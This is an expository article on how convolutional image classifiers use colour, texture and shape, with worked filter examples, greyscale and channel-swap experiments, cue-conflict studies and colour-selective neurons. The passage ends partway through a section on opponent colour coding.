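# How Colour and Texture Shape the Decisions of Convolutional Networks, and What This Adds to Understanding the Whole Model

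## How an image classifier works, and what colour, texture and shape mean here

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes the pixels of an image and gives a score to every label in a fixed list. Choosing the right label is called image classification, the task that made CNNs well known. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), CNNs dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, a newer design, have since taken over.

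An image classifier can use several kinds of evidence in a photograph of a cat, including the colour of the fur, its pattern and the animal's outline. For about a decade, researchers have tried to isolate one kind at a time and measure how much a network's answers depend on it. They still disagree about whether texture or shape matters more, and it is unclear how much studying one kind of evidence helps in understanding the whole network. Knowing how a network turns pixels into a label makes both questions easier to follow.

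### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, which hold the amounts of red, green and blue light at each pixel. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across these grids. Each filter spans all the channels. In an example from Li and colleagues, the image is 32 pixels square and the filter measures 5×5×3. At each position the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 pixel values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, called the bias. The result is a single number, which is large when the patch matches the filter well. The filter fits into 28×28 positions, so it produces a 28×28 grid of numbers, called its activation map. Six filters produce six maps. The next layer treats these as an image with six channels, and from then on the channels no longer stand for red,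 green or blue.

A smaller example shows how a filter can pick out colour. The image is a strip two pixels high and four wide, with red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column is white (1, 1, 1), the second is dark grey (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the last two are red (0.9, 0.2, 0.2). A 2×2 filter with no bias slides across the strip, with weights of +1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue at all four positions. Each pixel contributes its red value minus its green value, which is 0 for white and grey and 0.7 for red. For comparison, a second filter has weights of +1 for all three channels in its left column and −1 for all three in its right column.

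| Columns under the filter | Red-minus-green filter | Left-minus-right filter |
|---|---|---|
| white, dark grey | 0 | 4.8 |
| dark grey, red | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| red, red | 2.8 | 0 |

The step from white to dark grey is the biggest change of brightness in the strip. The first filter outputs zero there, while the second outputs its highest value. The first filter ignores differences between greys, but its output still depends partly on the lighting. Halving the light on the red columns reduces its output there from 2.8 to 1.4.

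Training sets these weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many labelled images in whatever direction reduces the error. According to Li and colleagues, first-layer filters often become detectors of oriented edges and of "opposing colors", much like the two in the table. Filters in deeper layers tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters.

After each convolution, the network applies a simple function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. The −1.4 in the table becomes 0. The red-minus-green filter would also give 0 for a green surface, so the network needs another filter with the signs reversed to detect green as well. ReLU also makes it useful to stack layers, because a stack of convolutions with nothing between them is equivalent to one larger convolution.

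Pooling then shrinks the maps. Max pooling with a 2×2 window keeps the largest of every four neighbouring values, so a block containing 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. The network loses the exact position of the 6 within the block, which makes small shifts of the image matter less.

Each number in the network has a receptive field, which is the part of the image that can influence it. With filters K pixels wide, L convolutional layers give a receptive field 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels wide. Ten layers of 3×3 filters reach only 21 pixels, and an image 224 pixels across would need 112 such layers before one number could depend on its full width. Pooling widens the receptive field faster, because after one 2×2 pooling step each further 3×3 filter spans twice as many of the original pixels. A number whose receptive field is 21 pixels wide may depend on the tip of an ear, but it cannot depend on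 the whole outline of a cat that fills the picture. A wide receptive field allows the network to use the outline but does not guarantee that it will.

The last layers combine the final maps into one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(N))]

Here s(k) is the score of class k and N is the number of classes. Only the differences between scores affect the percentages. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a cat with the output of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers: 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox, 3.3% Siamese cat. The first figure is about four times the second, a lead of about 1.4 in the raw scores. A grey fox has pointed ears, greyish fur and a build not very far from a cat's, so its score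 could be due to colour, texture or shape, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

### ImageNet

Most research on this question uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the smaller set from the yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers found candidate pictures by entering the class names, in several languages, into image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

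The competition made CNNs famous through a network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first published in 2012) describes the network, which has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet's top prediction was wrong for 37.5% of the 2010 test images, and its top five predictions missed the correct label for 17.0%. Both error rates were considerably lower than those of earlier methods.

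Each picture in the training data has one label, which doesn't specify what evidence should support it. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) points out that training doesn't favour any particular kind of evidence, so the network can use any property of the pixels that lowers the error. The choice of classes is also unusual, with dog breeds making up 120 of the 1,000 since 2012. Dogs share a body plan, so coat and small details of the head probably separate many breeds better than the overall outline does. A network trained on a different list of classes might well rely on different evidence.

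### Colour, texture, global shape, local shape

Geirhos and colleagues use "cue" for a property of the image that can serve as evidence for a class, and "feature" for something the network has learned to respond to. The distinction matters because a network may have no feature that closely matches a cue people find obvious.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines colour as chromatic information, independent of layout and texture. Texture is a surface pattern whose local statistics stay roughly the same across a region, such as fur or brick. Geirhos and colleagues use this definition of texture, under which a picture packed with bottles counts as a texture, although a single bottle has a shape. Global shape is the overall outline and arrangement of an object, and local shape is the contour of a small part, such as an ear or a wheel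 rim. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an iPod and a comic book, which are both rectangles and can be told apart only by their smaller structures.

Definitions of texture differ slightly across the literature. Burgert and colleagues include fine surface detail and rapid local variation as well as repeating patterns. Kim and colleagues require a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, as a honeycomb does. A single scratch on a car door would count as texture under the first definition but not the second. Two studies of texture can therefore alter somewhat different properties of an image.

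Even with agreed definitions, the cues overlap in any real photograph. A tabby cat's outline is global shape, but it is visible only where the cat differs from the background in colour, brightness or texture. The ear is local shape, but it is also part of the outline, and its edge consists partly of hairs. The fur is texture, yet each stripe has its own contour, and the stripes exist because dark hair alternates with lighter hair. Blurring the photograph to remove the fur texture also softens the tip of the ear. Cutting the photograph into squares and shuffling them to destroy the outline also cuts through the ear. Converting it to greyscale comes closest to removing one cue without affecting the others, but even that can erase a boundary between two colours of equal brightness.

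A whole dataset adds a statistical problem to the physical one. Baker and colleagues note that texture and shape are highly correlated in natural images. For example, things with a cat's outline nearly always have a cat's fur. A network's high accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore cannot show which of the two it relied on.

### The early belief in shape

For some years most researchers assumed that convolutional networks classified images by shape. In their review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a first layer that detects edges, a second that finds arrangements of edges, a third that may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that detect objects as combinations of parts. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote in the same year that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category".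 Geirhos and colleagues, who quote both passages, named this view the shape hypothesis.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found evidence that CNNs are sensitive to shape. They tested three CNNs on drawings of 61 common objects, each shown in colour, in greyscale and as a silhouette. Although the networks had been trained on photographs, they named about 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Greyscale lowered performance by about 15%, and silhouettes lowered it by a further 30%, but it stayed far above chance. People also did worst on the silhouettes, though better than the networks. In a second experiment with nine invented shapes, the upper layers of the networks grouped the shapes much as people do, more by whether they were spiky, smooth or cube-like than by how many pixels they shared.

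We can fairly conclude from this that a CNN can sometimes name an object from its shape alone. This is weaker evidence that CNNs recognise photographs by shape, since photographs also contain the cues that silhouettes lack. A silhouette keeps both the small contours and the overall outline, so success on silhouettes does not show which of the two the network used. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues reported that CNNs usually follow texture when it points to one class and shape to another, and the shape hypothesis was no longer the default explanation.

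### Encoded, relied on, preferred

Much of the later argument comes from confusing three questions about a cue. Is it encoded, meaning that it can be recovered from the numbers inside the network? Does the network rely on it, so that accuracy on ordinary images drops without it? And does the network follow it when another cue points to a different class? Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish these questions most clearly in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, where they call the second feature reliance and the third cue preference.

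An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a classifier sorts images into tabby cats, grey foxes, elephants and rhinoceroses. The cats and foxes have the same fur, the elephants and rhinoceroses have the same hide, and all four animals have different outlines. For each image, the classifier gives a class three points for a matching surface and two for a matching outline.

| Image | Tabby | Grey fox | Elephant | Rhinoceros |
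|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary tabby | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| tabby, surface removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tabby, outline removed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| tabby outline, elephant hide | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The classifier stays just as accurate when the surface is removed, but when the outline is removed it has to guess between two animals and its accuracy halves. Judged by which cue it relies on, it is therefore a shape classifier. Judged by which cue it prefers, it is a texture classifier, because it follows the surface on the image with conflicting cues and would do so on every such image. These results are consistent because texture has more weight in the sum, while shape provides information that texture cannot replace. Burgert and colleagues make a related point about real networks, in which a cue may determine the decision when cues conflict because it is more salient, not because it is more predictive.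 Jiang and colleagues likewise see no necessary contradiction between preferring texture and relying more heavily on shape.

If the same classifier also recorded the animal's colour but multiplied it by zero before adding up the points, colour would be encoded but would have no effect on any answer. Something like this seems to happen with shape in real CNNs. Jiang and colleagues cite Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) and Islam and colleagues (2021) for the finding that shape can remain present in a network's intermediate layers when it does not determine the output. Showing that another cue overrides shape therefore does not show that the network failed to capture shape, a difficulty Baker and colleagues call the latency problem. Likewise, finding a cue in the intermediate layers does not show that the decision uses it.

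### One prediction, one component, the whole model

People also mean different things by explaining a network. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) distinguish local explanations, which cover the prediction for a single input, from global ones, which cover the network as a whole. For example, a map of the pixels that contributed most to the prediction "tabby cat" in one photograph is local, while a set of rules that reproduces the network's decisions on any input would be global. Zhang and colleagues treat the distinction as a scale, with explanations of a group of similar inputs in between.

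Their survey has a separate heading, "hidden semantics", for work that interprets particular neurons or layers. This is component-level analysis, which includes tracing circuits, small groups of connected features that carry out a computation together. It is separate from the local-to-global scale, which measures how many inputs an explanation covers rather than which part of the network it explains. Even if we know what a neuron responds to across a million images, we may not know what the rest of the network does with its output.

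A whole-model account must cover much more. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe a global explanation as one that covers a model's complete decision logic across all categories. They split a recognition model into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. They find that most research concerns the classifier and the numbers it receives, while work on the extractor is at an early stage and deals mainly with its top layers. Yet the extractor does nearly all of a CNN's processing. A whole-model account need not be short. Zhang and colleagues count the Linux operating system's source code as interpretable, although it might overwhelm any single developer.

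A single-aspect study, such as one of colour or texture, isolates a property of the image, so it fits none of these descriptions exactly. Researchers can change the colour in thousands of photographs and record how the network's answers change, without looking inside the network. In a component-level analysis, they isolate a part of the network and then have to find out which properties of the image it responds to. Properties and parts need not match one to one. Information about colour may pass through hundreds of neurons in many layers, and one of those neurons may respond to a curved edge only when the edge is also orange.

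## What happens when colour is removed or altered

Researchers alter the colour of a picture in three main ways, all of which change the pixel values without moving anything.

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness value. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) calculates it as 0.29 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue and copies the result into all three channels, because the network still takes three channels as input. A channel swap rearranges the three values among the channels. In Singh and colleagues' version, the red channel receives the green values, the green channel the blue values and the blue channel the red values, which turns a red strawberry blue. They call such pictures incongruent, and pictures in their original colours congruent. Rotating the hue, which moves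 every pixel by the same angle around the colour wheel, can also produce unnatural colours. A swap that moves all three channels is the same as a rotation by a third of the circle in one direction or the other.

The table follows one pixel of a strawberry and one pixel of the leaf behind it.

| Version | Strawberry (red, green, blue) | Leaf (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.90, 0.20, 0.20: red | 0.20, 0.55, 0.20: green |
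| greyscale | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40: grey | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40: grey |
| channels swapped | 0.20, 0.20, 0.90: blue | 0.55, 0.20, 0.20: dark red |

Greyscale preserves contours and texture wherever they involve a change in brightness. Here the strawberry and the leaf are equally bright, so both become the same grey and the edge between them disappears. Swapping the channels keeps that edge but gives the network misleading colour information. The red-minus-green filter described earlier gives 0.7 per pixel on the original strawberry and 0 everywhere in the greyscale picture. In the swapped picture it gives 0 on the strawberry and 0.35 on the leaf. The swap also changes brightness, with the strawberry falling from 0.40 to 0.28 by the formula above. White, grey and black pixels stay unchanged because their three values are equal.

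### How much accuracy the networks lose

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) tested VGG-M, a CNN with five convolutional layers, on a subset of ImageNet photographs, first in colour and then in greyscale. The share of wrong top predictions rose from 27.50% to 51.12%, and the share of pictures whose correct label was missing from the top five rose from 10.14% to 26.37%. Retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, was 48.88/72.50, or 67%. Rafegas and colleagues take this as evidence against a common belief that colour is dispensable. But this was a preliminary test of one network, and some later networks lose less accuracy. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report that ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN, falls from 73.9% to 62.5% on the ImageNet validation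 images, a retained accuracy of 85%.

Singh and colleagues ran a wider test, training ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, on six datasets: CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), STL-10 (10 classes), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), CUB-200 (200 species of bird), Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower) and Oxford Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog). Some networks started from random weights and others from weights already trained on ImageNet. All the training pictures had their normal colours. The table gives the percentage of test images the networks classified correctly.

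| Dataset | From scratch: congruent | greyscale | incongruent | Pretrained: congruent | greyscale | incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 61.4 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| STL-10 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 47.5 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| CUB-200 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| Flowers | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
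| Pets | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |

Wrong colours do more harm than missing colours in every row. The loss ranges from a few points on STL-10 to 75 points on Flowers. Singh and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained three other CNN designs from scratch, and conclude that dependence on colour comes more from the dataset than from the architecture. They suggest that the number of classes may be part of the reason, since STL-10 and Pets have the fewest classes and show the smallest losses. But CIFAR-100 and Flowers have almost the same number of classes, and networks trained from scratch retain 51% of their accuracy in greyscale on CIFAR-100 and only 18% on Flowers, so how much the classes differ in colour probably matters more.

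Pretraining makes the networks less dependent on colour, but the size of the effect varies widely between datasets. Retained accuracy in greyscale rises from 18% to 67% on Flowers, from 20% to 40% on the birds and from 70% to 81% on Pets. On the other three datasets it rises by five points or less. The three datasets with larger gains have roughly 30 to 100 training pictures per class, while the others have 500. With so few examples, colour may be much easier to learn from random starting weights than the details of a petal or a beak, and pretraining on ImageNet would supply detectors for those details. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

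### Which classes depend on colour

An average over 1,000 classes can hide large differences between them. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) explained single predictions by searching for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's answer. For VGG16, a 16-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, yellow dominated the explanations of school buses. The explanations of minivans consisted mainly of edges and often lost the van's colour.

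To check this impression with numbers, they swapped the colour channels of the validation images in the two ways that move all three. A yellow bus becomes magenta under one swap and cyan under the other. They counted how many of the images that VGG16 had classified correctly kept their label. Of 42 school buses, four kept it under one swap and three under the other, an average of 8.3%. Of 21 minivans, 15 and 20 kept it, an average of 83.3%. In 80 of the 1,000 classes, at least 75% of the images lost their correct label.

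The 19 most affected classes are ten breeds of dog, seven foods, rapeseed and the goldfinch. No redbone, Rhodesian ridgeback, potpie or French loaf kept its label under either swap. Swapping the channels turns a brown dog an impossible colour, so its coat no longer helps identify its breed. The 19 least affected classes include tractors, trams and pickup trucks, which come in many colours. They also include zebras, photocopiers and two breeds of dog with white or grey coats, the Sealyham terrier and the Weimaraner. A channel swap hardly changes this second group, so the fact that VGG16 still recognised all 47 zebras doesn't show that it would recognise a red and green one.

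Greyscale has similarly uneven effects. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that the accuracy of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet CNN, fell by 67 points for dishes, 60 for fruits and 43 for vegetables, but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles and not at all for seats or electronic equipment. Among individual classes, it fell by 84 points for lifeboats and 58 for tennis balls, even though both have distinctive shapes. The sensitive classes had a characteristic colour in the training photographs, whereas the insensitive groups varied widely in colour.

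Tests with broader categories can hide this dependence. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), three networks sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories. Their accuracy fell by only 4.81% on average in greyscale, while people's fell by 1.88%. The categories include no food and group all dogs together, so a network that mistakes a grey redbone for another hound is still marked correct.

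### From lost accuracy to reliance on colour

When colour is removed or altered, a network's accuracy can fall simply because the test images differ from the training images, a problem known as domain shift. Training sets of colour photographs contain few greyscale images and probably no blue strawberries. A fall in accuracy is therefore not a direct measure of how much the network relies on colour.

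Singh and colleagues measured one aspect of this shift by comparing the distributions of pixel values in altered and original pictures. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Greyscale gave a smaller divergence than the swap on every dataset (0.06 against 0.10 on STL-10), and they suggest this may be why greyscale reduced accuracy less. But the divergence cannot explain the differences between datasets. Tiny ImageNet has the same two divergences as STL-10, yet the networks trained from scratch retain 47% of their accuracy in greyscale on Tiny ImageNet and 91% on STL-10.

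To make a network familiar with strange colours, researchers also trained a pretrained network on pictures with randomly switched channels and other colour changes, then on ordinary pictures. On Flowers, it scored 97.2% on congruent (normally coloured) images, 96.2% on incongruent ones and 85.4% in greyscale, compared with 97.4%, 56.3% and 64.8% for ordinary pretrained networks. The ordinary networks therefore depended on correct colours, but the extra training removed most of that dependence while lowering congruent accuracy by only 0.2 points. On birds, accuracy on incongruent images rose from 17.6% to 69.9%, but accuracy on congruent images fell by six points, and greyscale accuracy reached only 45.4%. Pictures with switched channels still contain differences between colours, which greyscale removes, so this network may still have used colour in some form.

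In a comparable experiment on ImageNet, Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on colour photographs while also making it match the outputs of a second network trained only in greyscale. It was 74.6% accurate on ordinary images, slightly better than the standard network, and lost 5.1 points in greyscale, compared with the standard network's 11.5. More than half of the usual loss was avoidable. We can't tell from this how much of the original loss was due to domain shift, because training with greyscale images both makes them familiar and makes the network rely less on colour.

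For face recognition, *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) compares networks trained and tested entirely in greyscale with networks trained and tested entirely in colour, which avoids a mismatch between training and test images. The deeper networks were about equally accurate with and without colour. This may not hold for flowers or food, but it shows that colour can be unnecessary for a task even if a network trained in colour uses it.

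In *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), a network guessed colours for greyscale ImageNet pictures, and a VGG classifier then labelled the coloured versions. Green snake, orange and goldfinch were among the classes that improved most over greyscale. The network guessed the colours from the greyscale pictures alone, so those pictures must already have contained useful evidence about the class. The classifier could use more of that evidence once it took the form of colour.

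Unaltered photographs are a useful check because image processing cannot cause errors on them. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* reports that GoogLeNet often misclassifies both greyscale and unripe strawberries, and that neither kind activates a neuron that responds to red objects. Unripe strawberries may be rare in the training data, so unfamiliarity may still explain some of the errors. Even so, these results and the large differences between classes make it hard to attribute the whole loss of accuracy to domain shift.

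A small loss of accuracy in greyscale also doesn't show that a network ignores colour in the everyday sense, which includes light and dark. A greyscale school bus still has a pale body with dark windows. Networks use such differences. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) found that changing the contrast affected how ResNet18 and VGG11 classified jigsaw puzzles, probably because it altered the visibility of the edges between pieces. Greyscale conversion and channel swaps also change the whole picture, including the grass and sky, so some of the loss on goldfinches could come from the foliage behind them.

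### Shape against colour

Whereas the tests above measure reliance, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, measured preference by making shape and colour point to different answers. They borrowed the method from psychology research, which had found that people tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape. Each trial used three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork to be named, a black tuning fork that matched its shape and a silver guitar capo that matched its colour. Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, turned each picture into a list of numbers, taken from just before the softmax. The silver fork then received the label of whichever match had the more similar list.

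The shape bias in this test is the proportion of trials in which the network selects the shape match over the colour match, so 0.5 means no preference. Inception scored 0.68 on pictures from psychology experiments and 0.97 on objects found through an image search. The lower figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten sets of objects on five backgrounds each. Both figures measure the preference for shape over colour, not over texture.

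Ritter and colleagues also trained Inception 15 times from different random weights. On the psychology pictures, the average bias was 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049, and bias fluctuated considerably during training. The networks had nearly identical accuracy, and their bias did not correlate significantly with it, so we can't infer from a network's accuracy how strongly it prefers one cue to another. Ritter and colleagues advise caution in using such networks to learn kinds of fruit from single examples, because colour often defines a fruit better than shape does.

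In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) replied with a larger test and argued that CNNs have no intrinsic shape bias. They used negatives, in which each pixel value x becomes 1 − x. Light areas turn dark and colours turn into their opposites, but people can usually recognise the object. A small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of natural photographs in ten classes, scored 79.7% on ordinary test images and 38.7% on negatives. When also trained on negatives, it scored about 78% on both.

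A third version learned to give negatives the wrong label, so that a negative of a car counted as a bird. It scored 75.4% on ordinary images and 75.7% on negatives when measured against the altered labels. Shape alone could not have produced this result, since a car and its negative have the same outline. The three networks were similarly accurate on ordinary photographs but classified negatives very differently.

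Hosseini and colleagues then added negatives of nine classes to the training data and tested the network on negatives of the tenth. It classified 75.8% correctly, but only 15.6% without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the inputs to each layer to a standard mean and spread. A CNN can therefore learn to ignore reversed brightness even in a class whose negatives it has not seen, though in these experiments it needed batch normalisation.

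The argument against an intrinsic shape bias is convincing, but the 38.7% is poor evidence that the first network relied on colour, because negatives reverse the direction of every edge. The left-minus-right filter described earlier, which gave 4.8 at a step from white to dark grey, would give −4.8 on the negative, which ReLU would turn into 0. A network could depend entirely on contours and still fail if its detectors responded only to edges with the lighter side in a particular position. Negatives also differ more from ordinary photographs than swapped images do. On STL-10, Singh and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.30 for negatives and 0.10 for the swap. These results do not contradict Ritter and colleagues, who found that trained networks favour shape over colour when the two conflict, but did not claim that every CNN must.

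### Newer networks

Burgert and colleagues tested older and newer networks on greyscale versions of 800 photographs in 16 broad categories. A ResNet-50 with basic training retained 92% of its accuracy, and one with a modern training recipe retained 95%. The more recent CNNs ConvNeXt and ConvNeXtV2 retained 96% and 97%. A vision transformer and CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, each retained 98%, and people retained 99.9%. Newer networks generally lose less accuracy, but EfficientNet, a CNN from 2019, retained 99%. The test was easy because the researchers had mostly chosen photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

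*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) likewise reports very small changes between colour and greyscale across 76 networks. The 76 exclude 12 other networks, including AlexNet, that scored below 50% on greyscale images with reduced contrast, so the result covers only networks that perform fairly well without colour.

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, colour still matters. Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 for 300 passes through the data with modern techniques. It scored 75.9% on ordinary images but averaged 64.0% across nine hue rotations. Training that makes a network follow shape more often doesn't remove this dependence. A ResNet-34 trained partly on images with altered textures lost 9.7 points of accuracy in greyscale, not much less than the standard network's 11.5.

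*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) examines five newer models, including CLIP and DINOv2. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal representations identified an object's class less accurately from greyscale images than from colour ones, but the class was still clearly recoverable, and accuracy was higher in deeper layers. These results show what information the models encode but don't establish which of it they rely on for their own outputs.

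A model that loses little accuracy in greyscale may be ignoring colour that it needs for other tasks. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The ordinary model's success rate fell to nearly zero in greyscale. A model trained with varied lighting and colours succeeded about 90% of the time on one set of tasks, with or without colour. It had learned to ignore colour, and still succeeded because those tasks rarely required it to choose between objects that differed only in colour. Ignoring colour would be a serious fault in a robot asked to pick up the red cup and leave the blue one.

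## Neurons that respond to colour

Tests with greyscale and recoloured pictures measure how much a network's answers depend on colour. To find where the network processes colour, which these tests don't show, researchers examine individual neurons. In a CNN, a neuron usually means one filter, so a layer with 96 filters has 96 neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a particular patch of the image.

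### The colour selectivity index

Rafegas and colleagues, who measured how much accuracy VGG-M loses in greyscale, also devised a score for how selective a neuron is for colour. They begin by finding the patches of ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most strongly. They keep up to 100, all with at least 70% of the neuron's highest activation. Each patch is as large as the neuron's receptive field, which grows from 7×7 pixels in VGG-M's first layer to 139×139 in its fifth. They then average the patches into one picture, the neuron feature (NF):

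NF = [w(1) × I(1) + w(2) × I(2) + … + w(N) × I(N)] / N

Here I(j) is the j-th patch and w(j) is its activation divided by the neuron's highest activation, so patches that activate the neuron more strongly count for more. A colour that the patches share remains after averaging, but different colours tend to cancel out. For example, red (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), green (0.2, 0.9, 0.2) and blue (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) average to grey if their weights are equal.

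The next step treats the colour of each pixel in the neuron feature as a point in a space with one axis for intensity, from dark to light, and two for colour. Principal component analysis finds the line along which these points vary most. Pixels on which the patches agree get more weight. The index is the angle between this line, v, and the intensity axis, b, divided by 90 degrees:

index = (1/90) × arccos[ b · v / (‖b‖ × ‖v‖) ]

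If the picture varies only in brightness, the two lines coincide and the index is 0. If it varies only in colour, they are at right angles and the index is 1.

As an invented example, suppose a neuron feature contains two colours in equal amounts, so that its main line runs from one to the other. The usual form of this colour space is a rotation of red-green-blue (RGB) space. Rotation leaves angles unchanged, so we can use RGB values, with (1, 1, 1) as the intensity axis. The red and green below are those of the strawberry and leaf in the earlier example.

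| Colours in the neuron feature | Difference between them (v) | Angle | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| white, dark grey | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0° | 0 |
| red, dark grey | (0.7, 0, 0) | 54.7° | 0.61 |
| red, green | (0.7, −0.35, 0) | 75.0° | 0.83 |

In the last row, b · v is 0.35, and the lengths of b and v are 1.73 and 0.78. Dividing b · v by the product of the lengths gives 0.26, the cosine of 75 degrees.

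Averaging the patches can hide a neuron's dependence on colour. If a neuron responds strongly to red and to cyan but not to grey, its neuron feature could come out grey, and the index would be too low. Some later studies use another version of the index, which *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) applies to CLIP. It compares the neuron's activation on its 100 strongest patches with its activation on the same patches in greyscale. The score is 0 if the activation stays the same and 1 if it drops to zero, so the red-and-cyan neuron would score highly. The term "colour selectivity index" can therefore refer to somewhat different measures in different studies.

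### Where the colour-selective neurons are

Rafegas and colleagues found that 40% of the neurons in VGG-M's first convolutional layer and 30% in its second were colour selective. The figure was still around 20% in the deeper layers. They obtained similar results for two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S.

The share of colour-selective neurons falls with depth, but their number doesn't, because the deeper layers are larger. VGG-M has 96 neurons in its first layer, 256 in its second and 512 in each of the other three, so these percentages imply about 38 colour-selective neurons in the first layer, 77 in the second and roughly 100 in each deeper one. First-layer neurons mostly respond to edges, some of them coloured, whereas one neuron in the fourth layer responds to red mushrooms. For more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer, the 100 images that activated them most strongly came from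 fewer than 40 of the 1,000 classes.

Other studies find a similar progression. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports that in ResNet-50, neurons that respond to colours are most prominent near the input, those that respond to textures and materials in the middle, and those that respond to objects near the output. Vision transformers follow much the same order, although their design does not require it. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) describe colour and shape as strongly entangled in the deeper layers, where neurons represent whole objects or parts of objects together with their colours.

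Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, found that the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 was highly sensitive to changes in colour. They took the patches that most activated neurons in these networks, divided them into regions by colour, and changed the hue and strength of colour in each region. The result may still be compatible with a falling share of colour-selective neurons, because a neuron that responds to red mushrooms could lose much of its activation when the mushroom is changed to blue.

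The percentages also depend on the thresholds researchers choose. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) matches neurons to labelled concepts by comparing the image regions that activate them with regions showing the concept. With a looser activation threshold, more neurons get general labels such as colours and textures. Two neurons that behaved distinctly differently at a strict threshold were both labelled as detectors of "brown color" at a loose one. The 20% figure for VGG-M's deeper layers is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

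### Opponent coding

Biologists use a stricter test than selectivity, called opponency. A cell is opponent if some stimuli excite it (raise its activity above a baseline) and others inhibit it (lower its activity below that baseline). *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) traces the idea to recordings made in the 1950s and 1960s from the lateral geniculate nucleus of monkeys, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Russell De Valois and colleagues found cells there that were excited by red light and inhibited by green, others with the reverse pattern, and a further group that responded in the same way to blue and yellow.

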